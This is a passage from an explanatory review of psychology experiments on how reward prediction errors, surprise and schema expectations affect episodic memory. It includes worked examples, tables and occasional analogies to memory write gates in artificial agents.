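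Averages can also hide a threshold. Suppose an event enters memory only when its surprise exceeds 1, but attention and other influences add random variation with a standard deviation of 1. Events with a surprise of 0, 1 and 2 would then enter memory 16%, 50% and 84% of the time. The average would rise smoothly even though the brain either stored or dropped each event. A better test would compare only the events that people remember. If surprise works as a gate, people should remember barely surprising events in as much detail as very surprising ones, whereas if it gives a graded boost, the detail should increase with surprise.

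## Must a reward be better than expected, or only different?

A reward can be better or worse than expected, so its prediction error has a direction as well as a size, unlike the error caused by an unexpected face or word. Researchers disagree about whether the direction matters for memory. In the signed view, memory improves steadily as outcomes go from much worse than expected to much better. In the unsigned view, memory improves with the size of the error in either direction. The signed view fits the activity of dopamine cells, which fire more when rewards are better than expected, and the unsigned view fits that of the locus coeruleus, which responds to unexpected changes in either direction.

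An animal with a signed write gate would remember the bush that unexpectedly bore fruit but forget the one that unexpectedly hid a snake, whereas an animal with an unsigned gate would remember both. Designers of artificial agents also have to choose between signed and unsigned gates, although the choice doesn't arise in D-MEM because its score is never negative.

### One gamble, two rankings

Suppose a gamble pays 100 coins with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The expected reward is 80 coins, so a win gives a reward prediction error of 100 − 80 = +20 and a loss gives 0 − 80 = −80. People should remember the win better in the signed view, because +20 is higher than −80, but the loss better in the unsigned view, because 80 is larger than 20.

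| Chance of winning 100 coins | Outcome | Signed error | Unsigned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Win | +20 | 20 |
| 80% | Loss | −80 | 80 |
| 20% | Win | +80 | 80 |
| 20% | Loss | −20 | 20 |

A gate that stores any event with a signed error above 15 would keep the win from the 80% gamble and drop the loss. If the gate used unsigned error instead, it would keep both, and raising the threshold to 50 would make it keep only the loss.

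For the 20% gamble, both views rank the win first. It is therefore hard to distinguish the two views using an experiment whose largest prediction errors are all positive, and this problem affects some of the best-known evidence.

### Pictures that promise a reward

Jang, Nassar and colleagues (2019), in *Positive reward prediction errors during decision-making strengthen memory encoding*, had people gamble for points while looking at pictures. The players did not know that a memory test would follow. Each of the 160 trials had three stages:

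1. The screen showed the prize, between 1 and 100 points.
2. A new picture appeared for three seconds, showing something animate or inanimate. One category won more often than the other, and players had to learn which from experience. While looking at the picture, they chose to play or pass.
3. The picture disappeared and the result appeared. Players who had chosen to play won the prize or lost 10 points, and those who had passed saw what would have happened.

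Each stage could violate an expectation. Suppose the prize is 100 points, and animate pictures win 90% of the time and inanimate ones 10%. Playing is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89 points on average with an animate picture, but only 1 point with an inanimate one. Before the picture appears, the player can expect the average of the two, 45 points. An animate picture therefore produces a prediction error of +44, and an inanimate one an error of −44.

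To separate reward prediction error from surprise and uncertainty, Jang and colleagues occasionally changed the odds of reward without warning. They calculated what an ideal learner would have believed on each trial, and from that how improbable each result was (surprise) and how unsure the learner was about the current odds (uncertainty). Surprise rose sharply after any improbable result, good or bad, and uncertainty rose for a while afterwards. The reward prediction error when the picture appeared depended mainly on which category was currently more likely to be rewarded.

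The 199 players adjusted their expectations more after surprising results and in uncertain periods, but neither surprise nor uncertainty predicted which pictures they remembered. Of the prediction errors caused by the prize, the picture and the result, only the one caused by the picture predicted memory. The more a picture raised the expected reward, the better players later recognised it, provided they had chosen to play. The effect was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation, and was no stronger after 24 hours than after five minutes.

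In a second experiment with 174 people, Jang and colleagues tested whether a picture is memorable because it signals more reward than the player expected, or just because it signals a reward. They varied the odds of the two categories independently. Memory for a picture improved with the odds of its own category and got worse with the odds of the other. A prediction error should produce this pattern, because good odds for the other category raise the player's expectation before the picture appears.

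These results support the signed view, but they don't support a gate that stores successes and discards failures. The picture disappeared before the result was shown, and the prediction error from the result had no detectable effect on memory for the picture. As far as the data show, people remembered a promising picture equally well whether they then won or lost.

*Positive affect modulates memory by regulating the influence of reward prediction errors* also reports better recognition after positive errors, in a large group of people who made decisions for uncertain rewards. The benefit was greater with more positive affect (roughly, a better mood). If that is right, even a signed gate would treat the same event differently depending on mood.

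### Errors before and during the reward

Rouhani, Norman and Niv (2018) reached the opposite conclusion. Their participants estimated how much reward a scene would bring, then saw the scene together with the actual reward. Large errors improved memory for the scenes regardless of whether the reward was higher or lower than expected. Jang and colleagues point to two differences that might explain the conflict: Rouhani's participants did not choose whether to gamble, and the scene stayed on the screen when the reward appeared.

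Rouhani and Niv (2021), in *Signed and unsigned reward prediction errors dynamically enhance learning and memory*, tested the role of timing by showing two new pictures in every trial. The first was a cue for the kind of reward that was coming. People estimated the average value of that kind, then saw the reward with the second picture.

Experiment 1 had only one kind of reward, so the cue could not cause an error, but the rewards varied and their average sometimes jumped. In Experiment 2, indoor and outdoor scenes stood for two kinds of reward, which averaged either 40 and 60 cents or 20 and 80 cents. Someone who values outdoor scenes at 80 cents and indoor ones at 20 has a cue error of +60 when an outdoor scene appears and −60 when an indoor one does. If the outdoor scene then brings 65 cents, the outcome error is −15. The researchers fitted their learning models to data from 81 people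 in Experiment 1 and 685 in Experiment 2.

At the outcome, large errors improved memory for the second picture in both experiments, and their direction had no detectable effect. At the cue, however, people remembered the picture better when it signalled the more valuable kind of reward, as the signed view predicts. Large cue errors of either sign also improved memory among people who did not expect a memory test, but the evidence for this was weaker among people who did.

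The benefits were small here too. On a memory scale from 1 to 8, outcome pictures in Experiment 1 scored 5.79 when rewards varied widely and 5.54 when they varied little. When Rouhani and Niv later asked people to choose between the two pictures from one trial, they were more likely to choose the outcome picture if the reward had been better than expected. The sign of an error may therefore change how much people like something without changing how well they remember it.

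These findings largely agree with those of Jang and colleagues. In both studies, a signed error at the cue improved memory for the cue. In Experiment 2, as in the gambling task, errors at the outcome did not affect memory for a picture shown earlier, although Experiment 1 showed a weaker effect of this kind. A gate that followed both rules would store promising moments and shocking results, including disasters.

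### Learning words by guessing

The variable-choice task doesn't fit this division by timing, because its items are on the screen with the outcome and memory still seems to follow the signed error. De Loof, Ergo and colleagues (2018), in *Signed reward prediction errors drive declarative learning*, introduced it to test memory for pairs of words seen only once. The task works as follows:

1. A Dutch word appears above four Swahili words for four seconds.
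2. Frames appear around one, two or four of the Swahili words, and the person guesses the translation from the framed words.
3. A green frame and the sound of coins mark a right answer, which earns €0.28. A red frame and a buzzer mark a wrong one.
4. The Dutch word and its correct translation stay on the screen for five seconds so that the person can learn them.
5. In the memory test, the Dutch word appears with the same four Swahili words, and the person picks one again.

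The computer determines in advance whether a guess will count as right, so most of the "translations" are false. This lets researchers fix the chance of success at 100% with one option, 50% with two and 25% with four. With one option, the prediction error is always zero. With two, it is +0.50 for a right answer and −0.50 for a wrong one, and with four, it is +0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one.

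The two views differ on what should happen after a wrong guess. The error is −0.50 with two options and −0.25 with four, so people should remember the correct translation better after four options if the signed view is right, and better after two if the unsigned view is right. The 37 students in the analysis remembered it better after four. The signed model also fitted the whole data set better, with an AIC of 2834.5 against 2848.7 (AIC penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better).

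A second experiment with 40 people used pictures instead of the Dutch words and found much the same result. In both experiments, some people took the test immediately and others the next day. Viewing time does not explain the benefit, because people with more options spent less time per word but remembered more.

*Signed reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum drive episodic memory* (Buc Calderon, De Loof and colleagues, 2021) combined a new version of the task with brain scans. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, increased with the signed error, and a statistical analysis linked the error to later memory through this activity. This analysis relies on correlations, so it can't show that the activity strengthened the memories.

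Other findings make activity in the ventral striatum hard to interpret. Pine, Sadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge acquisition is governed by striatal prediction errors*, found that it also tracked how far new facts violated people's expectations. Jang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Wimmer and colleagues in which a stronger reward prediction error signal in this region was associated with weaker memory for pictures. Jang and colleagues suggest that, because the pictures were irrelevant to the decision, an error may have drawn attention away from them.

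### A rival explanation for the variable-choice results

Gurunandan, Greve and colleagues (2026), in *Does signed prediction error drive declarative memory?*, repeated the variable-choice task with English words, first without money (54 people in the analysis) and then with it (60 people). Money made little difference, and the overall pattern was similar, but this time the unsigned models fitted better than the signed one, by 4.4 AIC points without money and 7.8 with it.

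The participants' comments suggested a different explanation. Many had looked for patterns that might reveal the right translation, such as shared syllables or word length, so they could have favoured one of the four Swahili words before any frames appeared. In the memory test, someone who had forgotten the correct translation might have chosen that word instead.

The number of options affects how often the favourite is right. If all four words have frames, the person picks the favourite, and a right answer means that the favourite is correct. If only two have frames, the favourite is among them half the time. After a wrong answer, the favourite is never correct. Call the chance that the favourite is correct $q$. Gurunandan and colleagues fitted their model to De Loof's immediate test and estimated that people remembered the correct translation 57% of the time and otherwise fell back on their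 favourite 27% of the time. If they guessed among four words in the remaining cases, their accuracy would be

$$P = 0.57 + 0.43\,(0.27\,q + 0.73 \times 0.25).$$

| Options | Guess | Signed error | $q$ | Calculated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wrong | −0.50 | 0 | 65% |
| 4 | Wrong | −0.25 | 0 | 65% |
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0.25 | 68% |
| 2 | Right | +0.50 | 0.50 | 71% |
| 4 | Right | +0.75 | 1 | 76% |

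Accuracy rises with the signed error even though the formula doesn't contain prediction error. The only mismatch is that the model gives the top two rows equal accuracy, whereas De Loof and colleagues found a significant difference between them. The two repetitions showed little sign of that difference.

Ergo and colleagues had tried to rule out the influence of favourites in 2021 by letting the computer choose on half the trials. They still found that memory improved as the signed error increased. Gurunandan and colleagues reply that the data from those trials are also compatible with error having no effect.

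To separate the explanations, Gurunandan and colleagues dropped the frames. Sixty new participants could pick any of the four words, and they rated their confidence in each guess. Half the guesses counted as right. An unsure guess that turns out right gives a large positive error, and a confident one gives a small error, so both the signed and the unsigned view predict better memory after the unsure guess. If people instead tend to choose the word they first favoured, they should do better after the confident guess, because that word was correct and is easier for them to remember.

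The results followed the pattern expected from favourites. The model with favourites beat the signed model by 54 AIC points and the unsigned models by about 133. Two of the researchers, Greve and Henson, had previously argued for unsigned error, so the result did not favour their theory. However, the key interaction was only just significant (p = .049), and rating each guess probably made people think harder about their favourites. Such a strong memory for the guess itself could have hidden a small effect of prediction error.

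These doubts do not apply to the earlier experiments by Greve and colleagues on unexpected faces, because those tests never included the faces people had learned to expect.

Another weakness of several earlier studies is that their positive errors were larger than their negative ones, which can make an unsigned effect look signed, as with the 20% gamble. To address this, the preprint *Robust Effects of Signed Prediction Error on Declarative Memory* reports five experiments, with 379 people in total, in which the errors were either balanced or larger on the negative side. Memory followed the signed error in the first four. In the fifth, which tested people after a night, the pattern shifted towards unsigned error.

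Balancing the errors removes one reason to doubt the signed view, but that alone wouldn't stop people from falling back on their favourites. The overnight shift also conflicts with the results of De Loof and colleagues, whose participants showed a signed pattern the next day. If the shift is real, disasters could be remembered less well in the first few minutes but not in the longer term, and the longer term matters more for a lasting store.

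### When a prediction comes true

Memory can depend on the direction of an error even when no money is at stake. In *The effect of prediction error on episodic memory encoding*, Pupillo, Ortiz-Tudela and colleagues (2023) trained people to predict which category of object would follow a scene, such as a musical instrument after a beach. In Experiment 1, with 32 people, half the scenes led to one category 80% of the time and to two others 10% each. The other half led to all three equally often. Experiment 2, with 40 people, used two categories and a wider range of odds.

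After training, people made further predictions and saw a new object each time. Later they tried to recognise these objects among others. The prediction error was 1 minus how strongly the person expected the category that appeared. For someone who had learned the odds exactly, the error was 0.2 for a correct prediction after an 80% scene, 0.9 for a rare object after the same scene, and about 0.67 for any object after an unpredictable scene.

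The size of the prediction error had no overall effect on memory, because it worked in opposite directions for right and wrong predictions. Larger errors went with better memory when people had predicted correctly and with worse memory when they had predicted wrongly. People therefore remembered objects better after a lucky guess about an unpredictable scene than after an easy success, and they did worst on objects that contradicted a strong expectation. If being right counts as a reward, this pattern is signed, since memory was better the more the outcome exceeded expectations.

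Favourites can't easily explain this result, because people predicted a category but were tested on individual objects they had not seen when they made the prediction. The result is therefore better evidence for the signed view than the original variable-choice task.

It also conflicts with Experiment 1 by Greve and colleagues, in which people guessed the tone of an upcoming word and then remembered the unexpected words better. Pupillo and colleagues suggest that their participants, who had trained for a long time with fixed odds, may have dismissed the exceptions as uninformative chance events. But the rule in Greve's experiment was also stable, and few trials broke it. The difference between the memory tests may better explain the conflict. Greve and colleagues asked which word had gone with which scene, while Pupillo and colleagues asked only whether people had seen an object before, which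 they could answer from familiarity.

### What an experiment would need to separate the views

Whether people make a choice seems to matter most. Jang and colleagues found an effect only when people chose to play, and the signed patterns in the word and object tasks came from people who had committed to an answer. The unsigned effects at the outcome came from tasks in which people only estimated a reward. An outcome that confirms a choice may be worth storing because it shows what to do again. But choice can't be the whole explanation, since Rouhani and Niv found a signed effect at the cue when people made no choice, and Greve's participants remembered more after wrong guesses.

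Some apparently signed effects may also come from success alone, however likely that success was. *Trial-by-Trial Modulation of Associative Memory Formation by Reward Prediction Error* (2017) reports that people remembered associations better after positive feedback than after negative feedback. To establish an effect of prediction error, a study must also show that memory varies with the size of the error among the wins and among the losses.

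A suitable experiment could use lotteries with stated odds. Each pays 100 coins with a probability of 20%, 50% or 80%, so wins give prediction errors of +80, +50 and +20, and losses give −20, −50 and −80. Some trials have a guaranteed outcome and so no error. The participant chooses between two equally good lotteries on half the trials, and the computer chooses on the other half. A new, unrelated picture appears with the result, too late to affect the choice. Participants later report whether they saw each picture and which lottery it went with. They are tested on half the pictures within minutes and on the other half the next day.

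In the signed view, memory should rise steadily from −80 to +80. In the unsigned view, it should be lowest at zero and rise on both sides. If the rule depends on who chooses, memory should follow the signed pattern when the person picks and the unsigned pattern when the computer does. If only success matters, memory should be equally good for all wins and equally poor for all losses.

Adding lotteries with a prize of 10 coins would test whether reward matters. A win at 20% odds has the same surprisal, about 2.3 bits, for either prize, but the reward prediction error is +8 coins for the small prize and +80 for the large one. If people remembered both wins equally well, the improbability of the outcome would explain their memory better than the reward prediction error.

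## The case that expected events are remembered as well

People often remember information better when it fits a schema, their general knowledge of how a kind of situation usually goes. Psychologists have reported this for decades, along with better memory for odd items in uniform lists. The views compared so far all tie memory to some kind of error, so none of them explains why people would remember an event especially well when it turned out exactly as predicted.

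Both findings could hold if people remember very expected and very unexpected events better than those in between, so that a graph of memory against expectedness is U-shaped. Suppose people remember 60% of events at either extreme and 45% of those in the middle. An experiment that compares unexpected events with middling ones will show a benefit of surprise, one that compares expected events with middling ones will show a benefit of expectation, and one that compares the two extremes will show no difference. Many older experiments had only two conditions, so two of them could produce conflicting results that were both correct.

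### A theory with two memory systems

In 2012 van Kesteren and colleagues proposed a theory of the U-shape called SLIMM, for "schema-linked interactions between medial prefrontal and medial temporal lobe". It gives each end of the U to a different part of the brain:

- When an event fits an active schema, the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, helps the neocortex absorb the event quickly. It also inhibits the hippocampus, so details that have nothing to do with the schema get lost.
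- When an event violates the schema, the hippocampus records a snapshot of the whole episode, including incidental details. These may later help to correct the schema, so that the same prediction doesn't fail again.

Neither system does much to strengthen memory for a moderately expected event. The account of unexpected events is much like that in PIMMS, but the account of expected events departs from the original theory of complementary learning systems, in which the neocortex learns slowly.

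SLIMM makes three predictions besides the U-shape. People should recollect unexpected events with their context but only recognize expected events as familiar. Activity in the hippocampus should predict later memory mainly for unexpected events, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex mainly for expected ones. The two regions should also be less strongly coupled when an event is expected.

Van Kesteren and colleagues found the predicted difference between the regions in a 2013 brain-scanning study that paired objects with scenes, such as a tennis racquet with a tennis court or a swimming pool. But memory improved steadily from mismatched pairs to matched ones, so there was no U-shape to attribute to the two systems. In 2019, Greve, Cooper and colleagues did find memory advantages for both expected and unexpected events in one study, but they had taught people arbitrary rules about the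 values of objects, which are a poor substitute for knowledge built up over years.

### Objects in a virtual kitchen

In *Shape of U*, Quent, Greve and Henson (2022) tested the theory with knowledge that everyone already has. In four experiments, 137 adults explored a kitchen in virtual reality for 45 seconds and tried to memorise the locations of 20 objects. A kettle might stand on the counter (expected), on the table (neutral) or on top of the bin (unexpected). A few minutes later, participants returned to the kitchen, now without the objects, and tried to put each one back where they had seen it. They then saw pictures of each object in three places and tried to pick the right one. Finally, they rated how expected the locations were, from −100 to +100, so the analysis could use each person's own schema.

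People put objects back more accurately when the location had been very expected or very unexpected. Their mistakes, however, showed that they also used the schema to guess. In the first experiment, the places where people wrongly put objects had an average expectedness rating of about +41, compared with about +3 for correct placements.

Guessing of this kind can look like better encoding. Suppose someone remembers 40% of both expected and unexpected locations, and otherwise guesses that the object was where such things usually go. If that guess is right half the time for expected locations and never for unexpected ones, the person scores 40% + 60% × 0.5 = 70% for expected locations and 40% for unexpected ones, despite encoding both equally well.

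The three-picture test controls for this with matched lures, which are wrong options that are about as expected as the right one. A kettle on the bin appears beside kettles in two other odd places, so it doesn't help to know where kettles belong. Anyone who has forgotten the location has a one-in-three chance, and the difference disappears:

| Original location | Remembered | Correct when placing the object freely | Correct among three matched options |
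|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| Unexpected | 40% | 40% | 60% |

A U-shape in the matched test is therefore stronger evidence about memory. Quent and colleagues found one, but its statistical support is weaker than that for the U-shape in free placement. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Across all four experiments, the Bayes factor in favour of a U-shape was 387 for free placement and 13 for the matched test. The matched-test factor was 32 before the last and largest experiment, in which data from 72 participants slightly favoured no U-shape. When the researchers tested the two sides of the U separately, the Bayes factor for the matched test met their criterion of 6 on the expected side (8.5) but not on the unexpected side (3.9).

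The results also contradict SLIMM's prediction about recollection. People said they "remembered" a location, rather than finding it familiar, more often at both ends of the U, and expectedness had no clear effect on familiarity. They were told to say "remember" only if they recalled something besides the location, such as a thought they had at the time. Quent and colleagues acknowledge that people may have ignored this distinction, or that memory for locations may always depend on recollection. Kafkas and Montaldi (2018), in *Expectation affects learning and modulates memory experience at retrieval*, had found the pattern SLIMM predicts, but their participants learned which of six symbols came before which type of picture and were tested on the pictures themselves.

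### The search for two systems in the brain

In *Predictions and declarative memory encoding*, Raykov, Gurunandan and colleagues (2026) looked directly for the two systems by scanning 46 people during two tasks. In the first, participants found 90 objects in everyday rooms, such as an alarm clock on a bedside shelf or on a pillow. In the second, they read 180 sentences, mostly idioms, with the last word shown as a picture. For example, "Don't count your chickens before they..." might end with a picture of hatching or of cooking.

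Both memory tests used matched lures. For the rooms, people chose among three equally odd or equally ordinary locations, and the correct room appeared from a new angle so that they couldn't just recognise the image. For the sentences, they chose among three pictures they had seen before of the same kind of thing, such as three different bushes.

Memory followed a significant U-shaped curve in both tasks, but in the sentence task most of the evidence for the curve came from expected endings. The odds of remembering an expected ending were about three times the odds for a neutral one. The odds for an unexpected ending were only about 14% higher than for a neutral one, which was not a significant difference.

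The brain scans did not support SLIMM. In both regions, the link between activity and later memory did not depend on how expected the event was, with Bayes factors of 1.8 to 5.6 in favour of no dependence. The hippocampus was more active for expected endings than for unexpected ones, the opposite of what a surprise detector would show. Coupling between the two regions did not change with expectedness.

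These results count against SLIMM, but they don't rule it out. Hippocampal activity on its own did not predict later memory in either task, although it usually does in other studies, and an analysis that doesn't find the basic effect is unlikely to detect a change in its size. When Raykov and colleagues put both regions into one statistical model, each predicted memory, but still to the same degree for expected and unexpected events. They also had to exclude 11 people from the first task whose memory was at chance, perhaps because of the delay of about two and a half hours before the test.

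Defenders of the theory have other explanations. If the hippocampus responds to conflicts with particular memories rather than with general knowledge, as Varga and colleagues found, it may not respond to the kind of surprise that odd endings to familiar idioms produce. Raykov and colleagues also cite an experiment by Aitken and Kok, in which hippocampal activity reflected unexpected shapes early in learning but predicted shapes later. *No Effects of Predictability on Word-Meaning Priming and Incidental Memory* suggests that both systems probably contribute at every level of expectedness, but to different degrees, which would make the difference harder to detect. However, the less sharply SLIMM separates its two systems, the less it predicts beyond the U-shape.

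### The test changes the result

Four experiments with 138 people suggest that there may be no single curve to explain. Yacoby, Greve and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory*, showed people 200 scenes, each with one object in it. A museum hall might contain a sculpture of a lion or a packet of cigarettes. People rated each object on a four-point scale from highly expected to highly surprising. In the first memory test, they said whether they had seen the object before. In the second, a source memory test, they said whether they had judged it expected or surprising. These are the percentages of correct answers in the first two experiments, with 32 people in each:

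| Rating during study | Object recognised, same day | Object recognised, next day | Source correct, same day | Source correct, next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly expected | 73 | 55 | 46 | 40 |
| Moderately expected | 69 | 53 | 42 | 32 |
| Moderately surprising | 65 | 49 | 43 | 30 |
| Highly surprising | 64 | 49 | 57 | 38 |

Recognition declined as objects became more surprising, while source memory was better for highly expected and highly surprising objects than for those in between. The other two experiments gave similar results, although in one of them recognition rose slightly for highly surprising objects. The recognition advantage for expected objects came from recollection. In the first experiment, people said they "remembered" 57% of highly expected objects but only 35% of highly surprising ones, whereas SLIMM and PIMMS both predict more recollection for surprising objects.

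Guessing doesn't explain the recognition result, because the new objects in the test would have fitted the studied scenes just as well. But a schema can also help people find a memory they do have. Someone who sees a fishing rod may think of a riverbank, and then recognise the riverbank from the study phase. This strategy, which psychologists call "generate and recognise", works for a rod beside a river but not for a rod in a bakery, so people could recollect more expected objects even if they had encoded both kinds equally well. Yacoby and colleagues think this help during the test may have hidden a benefit of surprise during encoding.

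They explain the source results by suggesting that people mentally tag the clearest cases as "expected" or "surprising". A simpler possibility is that people remember how surprising each object was, with the same small error for all of them. A moderately expected object is close to the boundary between the two answers, so a small error can turn "expected" into "surprising", but a highly expected object is far from that boundary. Source memory would then be U-shaped even if people remembered every object equally precisely. The same-day test fits this account, with 15% and 17% wrong answers for the two extremes and 24% and 26% for the middle categories.

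A schema may make it easier to recognise that an object was present without improving memory for how it looked. Suárez, Lara and Ciria (2026), in *Differential effects of contextual congruency on recognition and retrieval of perceptual details*, tested 104 people online with objects that either suited a room or didn't. Recognition, corrected for false alarms, was better for the objects that suited the room (87 points against 81). But people were equally good at telling the original objects from similar ones that differed slightly in colour or shape, whether or not the objects suited the room (55 points in both cases).

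### What a U-shaped gate would store

A write gate that followed the U-shape literally would need two thresholds. It might store events with a surprisal below 1 bit or above 5 bits and drop everything in between. For the commuter on the urban road, almost every morning's drive would fall below 1 bit, so the store would fill with near-identical drives, which defeats the purpose of having a gate.

A more workable design would use less storage for expected events. Surprisal is also the number of bits an ideal code needs to record an outcome, given the model's probabilities. If a schema puts half of all kettles on the counter, an eighth on the table and 1 in 64 on the bin, recording these locations takes 1, 3 and 6 bits. A faint trace may be enough to recover the counter. The bin needs a full record, but it is surprising enough to trigger one. People may forget the table, because it needs more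 than a faint trace but isn't surprising enough to trigger a full record. Memory plotted against surprise would then be U-shaped, even though only surprise triggers a full record.

This account works for free placement but not for the test with matched lures. Telling three equally likely places apart takes about 1.6 bits, whether all three are ordinary or all three are odd, so the schema doesn't reduce the information needed. If memory in that test really is better at the expected end of the U, as the results suggest, people probably encoded the expected locations better and did not just fill them in later, and a gate that responds only to surprise can't produce that better encoding.

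### Moves that the players saw coming

An expected event isn't always one that somebody predicted. A chess player can fail to foresee an opponent's move and still recognise at once that it was a sensible one. Most experiments can't separate the two, because people tend to predict whatever is probable. Huang, Furness and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Predictions Facilitate Robust Memory Encoding Independently From Stimulus Probability*, separated them with a board game and an eye-tracker:

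1. People first played 40 or 80 games of four-in-a-row on a board of 4 by 9 squares, to learn which moves make sense.
2. In the laboratory, they looked at a half-finished game for 8 or 10 seconds. The squares they looked at showed which moves they were predicting.
3. A computer combined these looks with a model of good play and chose the next move on the spot. It could pick a probable move that the person had not predicted, for example, or a predicted one that was improbable.
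4. After eight boards and a short distraction, people saw the boards again and tried to recall each move.

People recalled about half the moves. When a person's prediction of a move was one standard deviation more accurate, the odds of recalling it were about 34% higher in the first experiment (37 people) and 40% higher in the second (95 people). An increase of one standard deviation in the move's probability raised the odds by 26% and 46%, respectively. The two effects were independent, so a confirmed prediction improved memory whether or not the move was probable. Large prediction errors did not improve memory.

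Eye movements during recall suggest that failed and correct predictions helped memory in different ways. After a failed prediction, people spent more time during recall looking at squares where a good player might move, apparently searching for the answer. After a correct one, they searched less, which suggests that they had encoded the move well enough to retrieve it directly. This may simply be because they were already looking at the right square when the move appeared. Huang and colleagues accept that this may be part of the explanation, although the time people spent looking at the move after it appeared did not predict memory.

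Huang and colleagues suggest that surprise did not improve memory in their task because about half of all predictions failed, so failure was not unusual. Each failure had a surprisal of only about 1 bit, compared with about 2.6 bits for the rarer violations in Experiment 1 by Greve and colleagues. But Huang and colleagues doubt that rarity fully explains the result, because the kitchen study balanced expected and unexpected locations and still found a benefit for unexpected ones. They also note that people learned nothing about rewards or the rules of the game from a failed prediction. Such a failure therefore had surprisal but little Bayesian surprise.

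The measure of prediction may also have hidden an effect. Huang and colleagues scored each prediction by the share of looks at empty squares that landed on the right one. Someone who stared at a single wrong square scored 0%, and someone who looked equally at 20 squares, including the right one, scored 5%. These scores are almost the same, even though the first person made a confident mistake and the second hardly made a prediction. PIMMS predicts a large benefit only for the confident mistake, so this study is a weak test of it.

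If confirmed predictions do improve encoding, a gate based on error will discard some of the events that people remember best. Lowering the threshold to keep them would also store events that people forget, such as an uneventful drive, because these produce little error too. A gate that imitated people would have to depend on whether the agent had actively predicted the outcome.

### Predicting the next scene while encoding this one

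Predicting what comes next may also affect memory for the present moment. Sherman and Turk-Browne (2020), in *Statistical prediction of the future impairs episodic encoding of the present*, showed people a stream of photographs in which some categories of scene reliably preceded others. Beaches might always come before mountains, while a third category appeared at random. Every photograph was new, so people could learn the order of the categories and still remember individual pictures. In a surprise memory test, they did worse on the predictive pictures, such as the beaches, than on the random ones. This difference tended to be larger in people whose hippocampus showed more signs of predicting the next category.

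Poskanzer, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues (2025) used almost the same arrangement of categories in *Successful Prediction Is Associated With Enhanced Encoding* and found the opposite. People remembered the predictive pictures better than the random ones, and were more likely to remember a picture if they had correctly predicted what would follow it.

Sherman (2026), in *How Prediction of the Future Affects Encoding of the Present*, traces the conflict to differences in the procedure:

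| | Sherman and Turk-Browne | Poskanzer and colleagues, Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| When people learned the order | While viewing the pictures tested later | Mostly beforehand |
| Prediction | Not requested | Requested for every picture |
| Time per picture | 1 second | 3 seconds |
| Memory for predictive pictures | Worse than for random ones | Better than for random ones |

The reconciliation relies on a theory that the hippocampus alternates between encoding the present and retrieving the past, and can't do both at once. To predict the next scene, a person has to retrieve what usually follows. With one second per picture, retrieval may leave too little time for encoding. With three seconds and a well-learned order, the person can finish the prediction and return to the picture. Earlier experiments on switching between encoding and retrieval fit this idea. They found interference when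 items were up to a second apart, but not when the gap was 1.5 seconds or more. Poskanzer's first experiment, in which people predicted one to four steps ahead, also fits. More distant predictions took longer and were associated with worse memory for the current picture.

Sherman questions whether a prediction must be correct for people to return to encoding. People don't yet know whether a prediction is right when they make it, so their return to encoding should depend on finishing the prediction, not on its accuracy. In two of Poskanzer's three experiments, the next picture was random, so it gave no feedback, yet correct predictions still went with better memory. Correct predictions also tended to be faster, so speed could explain the result. A person's attention may also vary from picture to picture, improving both prediction and memory when it is high. No experiment has yet varied viewing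 time and the amount of earlier practice separately, so the reconciliation remains a hypothesis.

A more recent experiment shows that predictive pictures aren't always remembered worse. In *Stress drives the hippocampus to prioritize statistical prediction over episodic encoding*, unstressed people remembered predictive pictures better than random ones the next day, while stressed people did not. The two groups differed in their memory for predictive pictures, but this difference was not significantly larger than the one for the other pictures, so the role of stress is uncertain.

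This research also offers a rival explanation for the commuter's memory. On an ordinary morning, the driver keeps thinking ahead to the next turn, which could leave less capacity for encoding the road. The sheep interrupt these predictions, so the driver would remember the sheep and forget the ordinary drives even if the brain had no gate that measured surprise. An artificial agent can usually compute a prediction and save a record at the same time, so its designer has no reason to copy this trade-off.

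### Replies from the defenders of surprise

The simplest reply is that a U-shaped curve also shows better memory for unexpected events, so surprise may still be one of the things that strengthen memory. However, this advantage is often weaker than the one for expected events. It fell short of the criterion in the kitchen study's matched test, was not significant in the sentence task and was mostly absent when Yacoby and colleagues tested recognition.

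Another reply is that much of the advantage for expected events arises at the test and so is weak evidence about encoding. This is convincing for free placement and plausible for object recognition, where people can generate a likely scene. Yacoby and colleagues also asked some participants to pick the scene in which they had seen each object. A bias in the wrong options spoiled that test. A follow-up experiment corrected the bias, and people then did better on the surprising pairs. The researchers suspect that competition between the options also influenced this result.

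Defenders can also argue that many of these experiments produce little surprise. Yacoby's and Suárez's participants saw an out-of-place object about half the time and may have come to expect one. They also judged how well objects fitted their scenes but didn't have to make a prediction beforehand. *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information* reports a U-shaped relation between memory and the size of the violation when people did make explicit predictions. Even then, memory first declined as outcomes departed further from the prediction, and it recovered only for larger-than-average violations.

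Experiments with facts and stories give more support to the idea that surprise improves memory. In their earlier review, Quent and colleagues describe a study in which people learned facts, such as how many weeks the Falklands War lasted, and better remembered the answers that violated their expectations. In another study, people read stories and remembered them better when the surprises were harder to explain, such as a missing belt rather than a missing wallet. Both studies used everyday knowledge, so artificial training can't explain the benefit.

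A theory in which both surprise and expectation improve memory is harder to refute, because almost any difference between two conditions fits one side of a U-shaped curve. It makes a firm prediction only if researchers establish, before testing memory, how expected each event is. The kitchen study did this by using other people's earlier ratings to choose the locations.

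## Does error or uncertainty mark where one event ends and the next begins?

Surprise could also affect memory by dividing experience into events, even if it doesn't make any single item easier to remember. People experience a morning continuously but remember it as separate events, such as making breakfast, getting dressed and driving to work. If failed predictions set the boundaries between events, they also determine what each episodic memory contains. Most theories say that prediction error causes these boundaries. The main alternative is prediction uncertainty, which can rise before anything unexpected happens.

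### Event Segmentation Theory

The psychologist Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues set out the dominant account, Event Segmentation Theory, in 2007. As *Organisation of event files* summarises it, people constantly compare what they expect with what happens, and they start a new event when the expectations become too inaccurate. The proposed mechanism works like this:

1. The person holds a working model of the current event, built from what they perceive and from a schema for that kind of event.
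2. They use the model to predict the next few moments.
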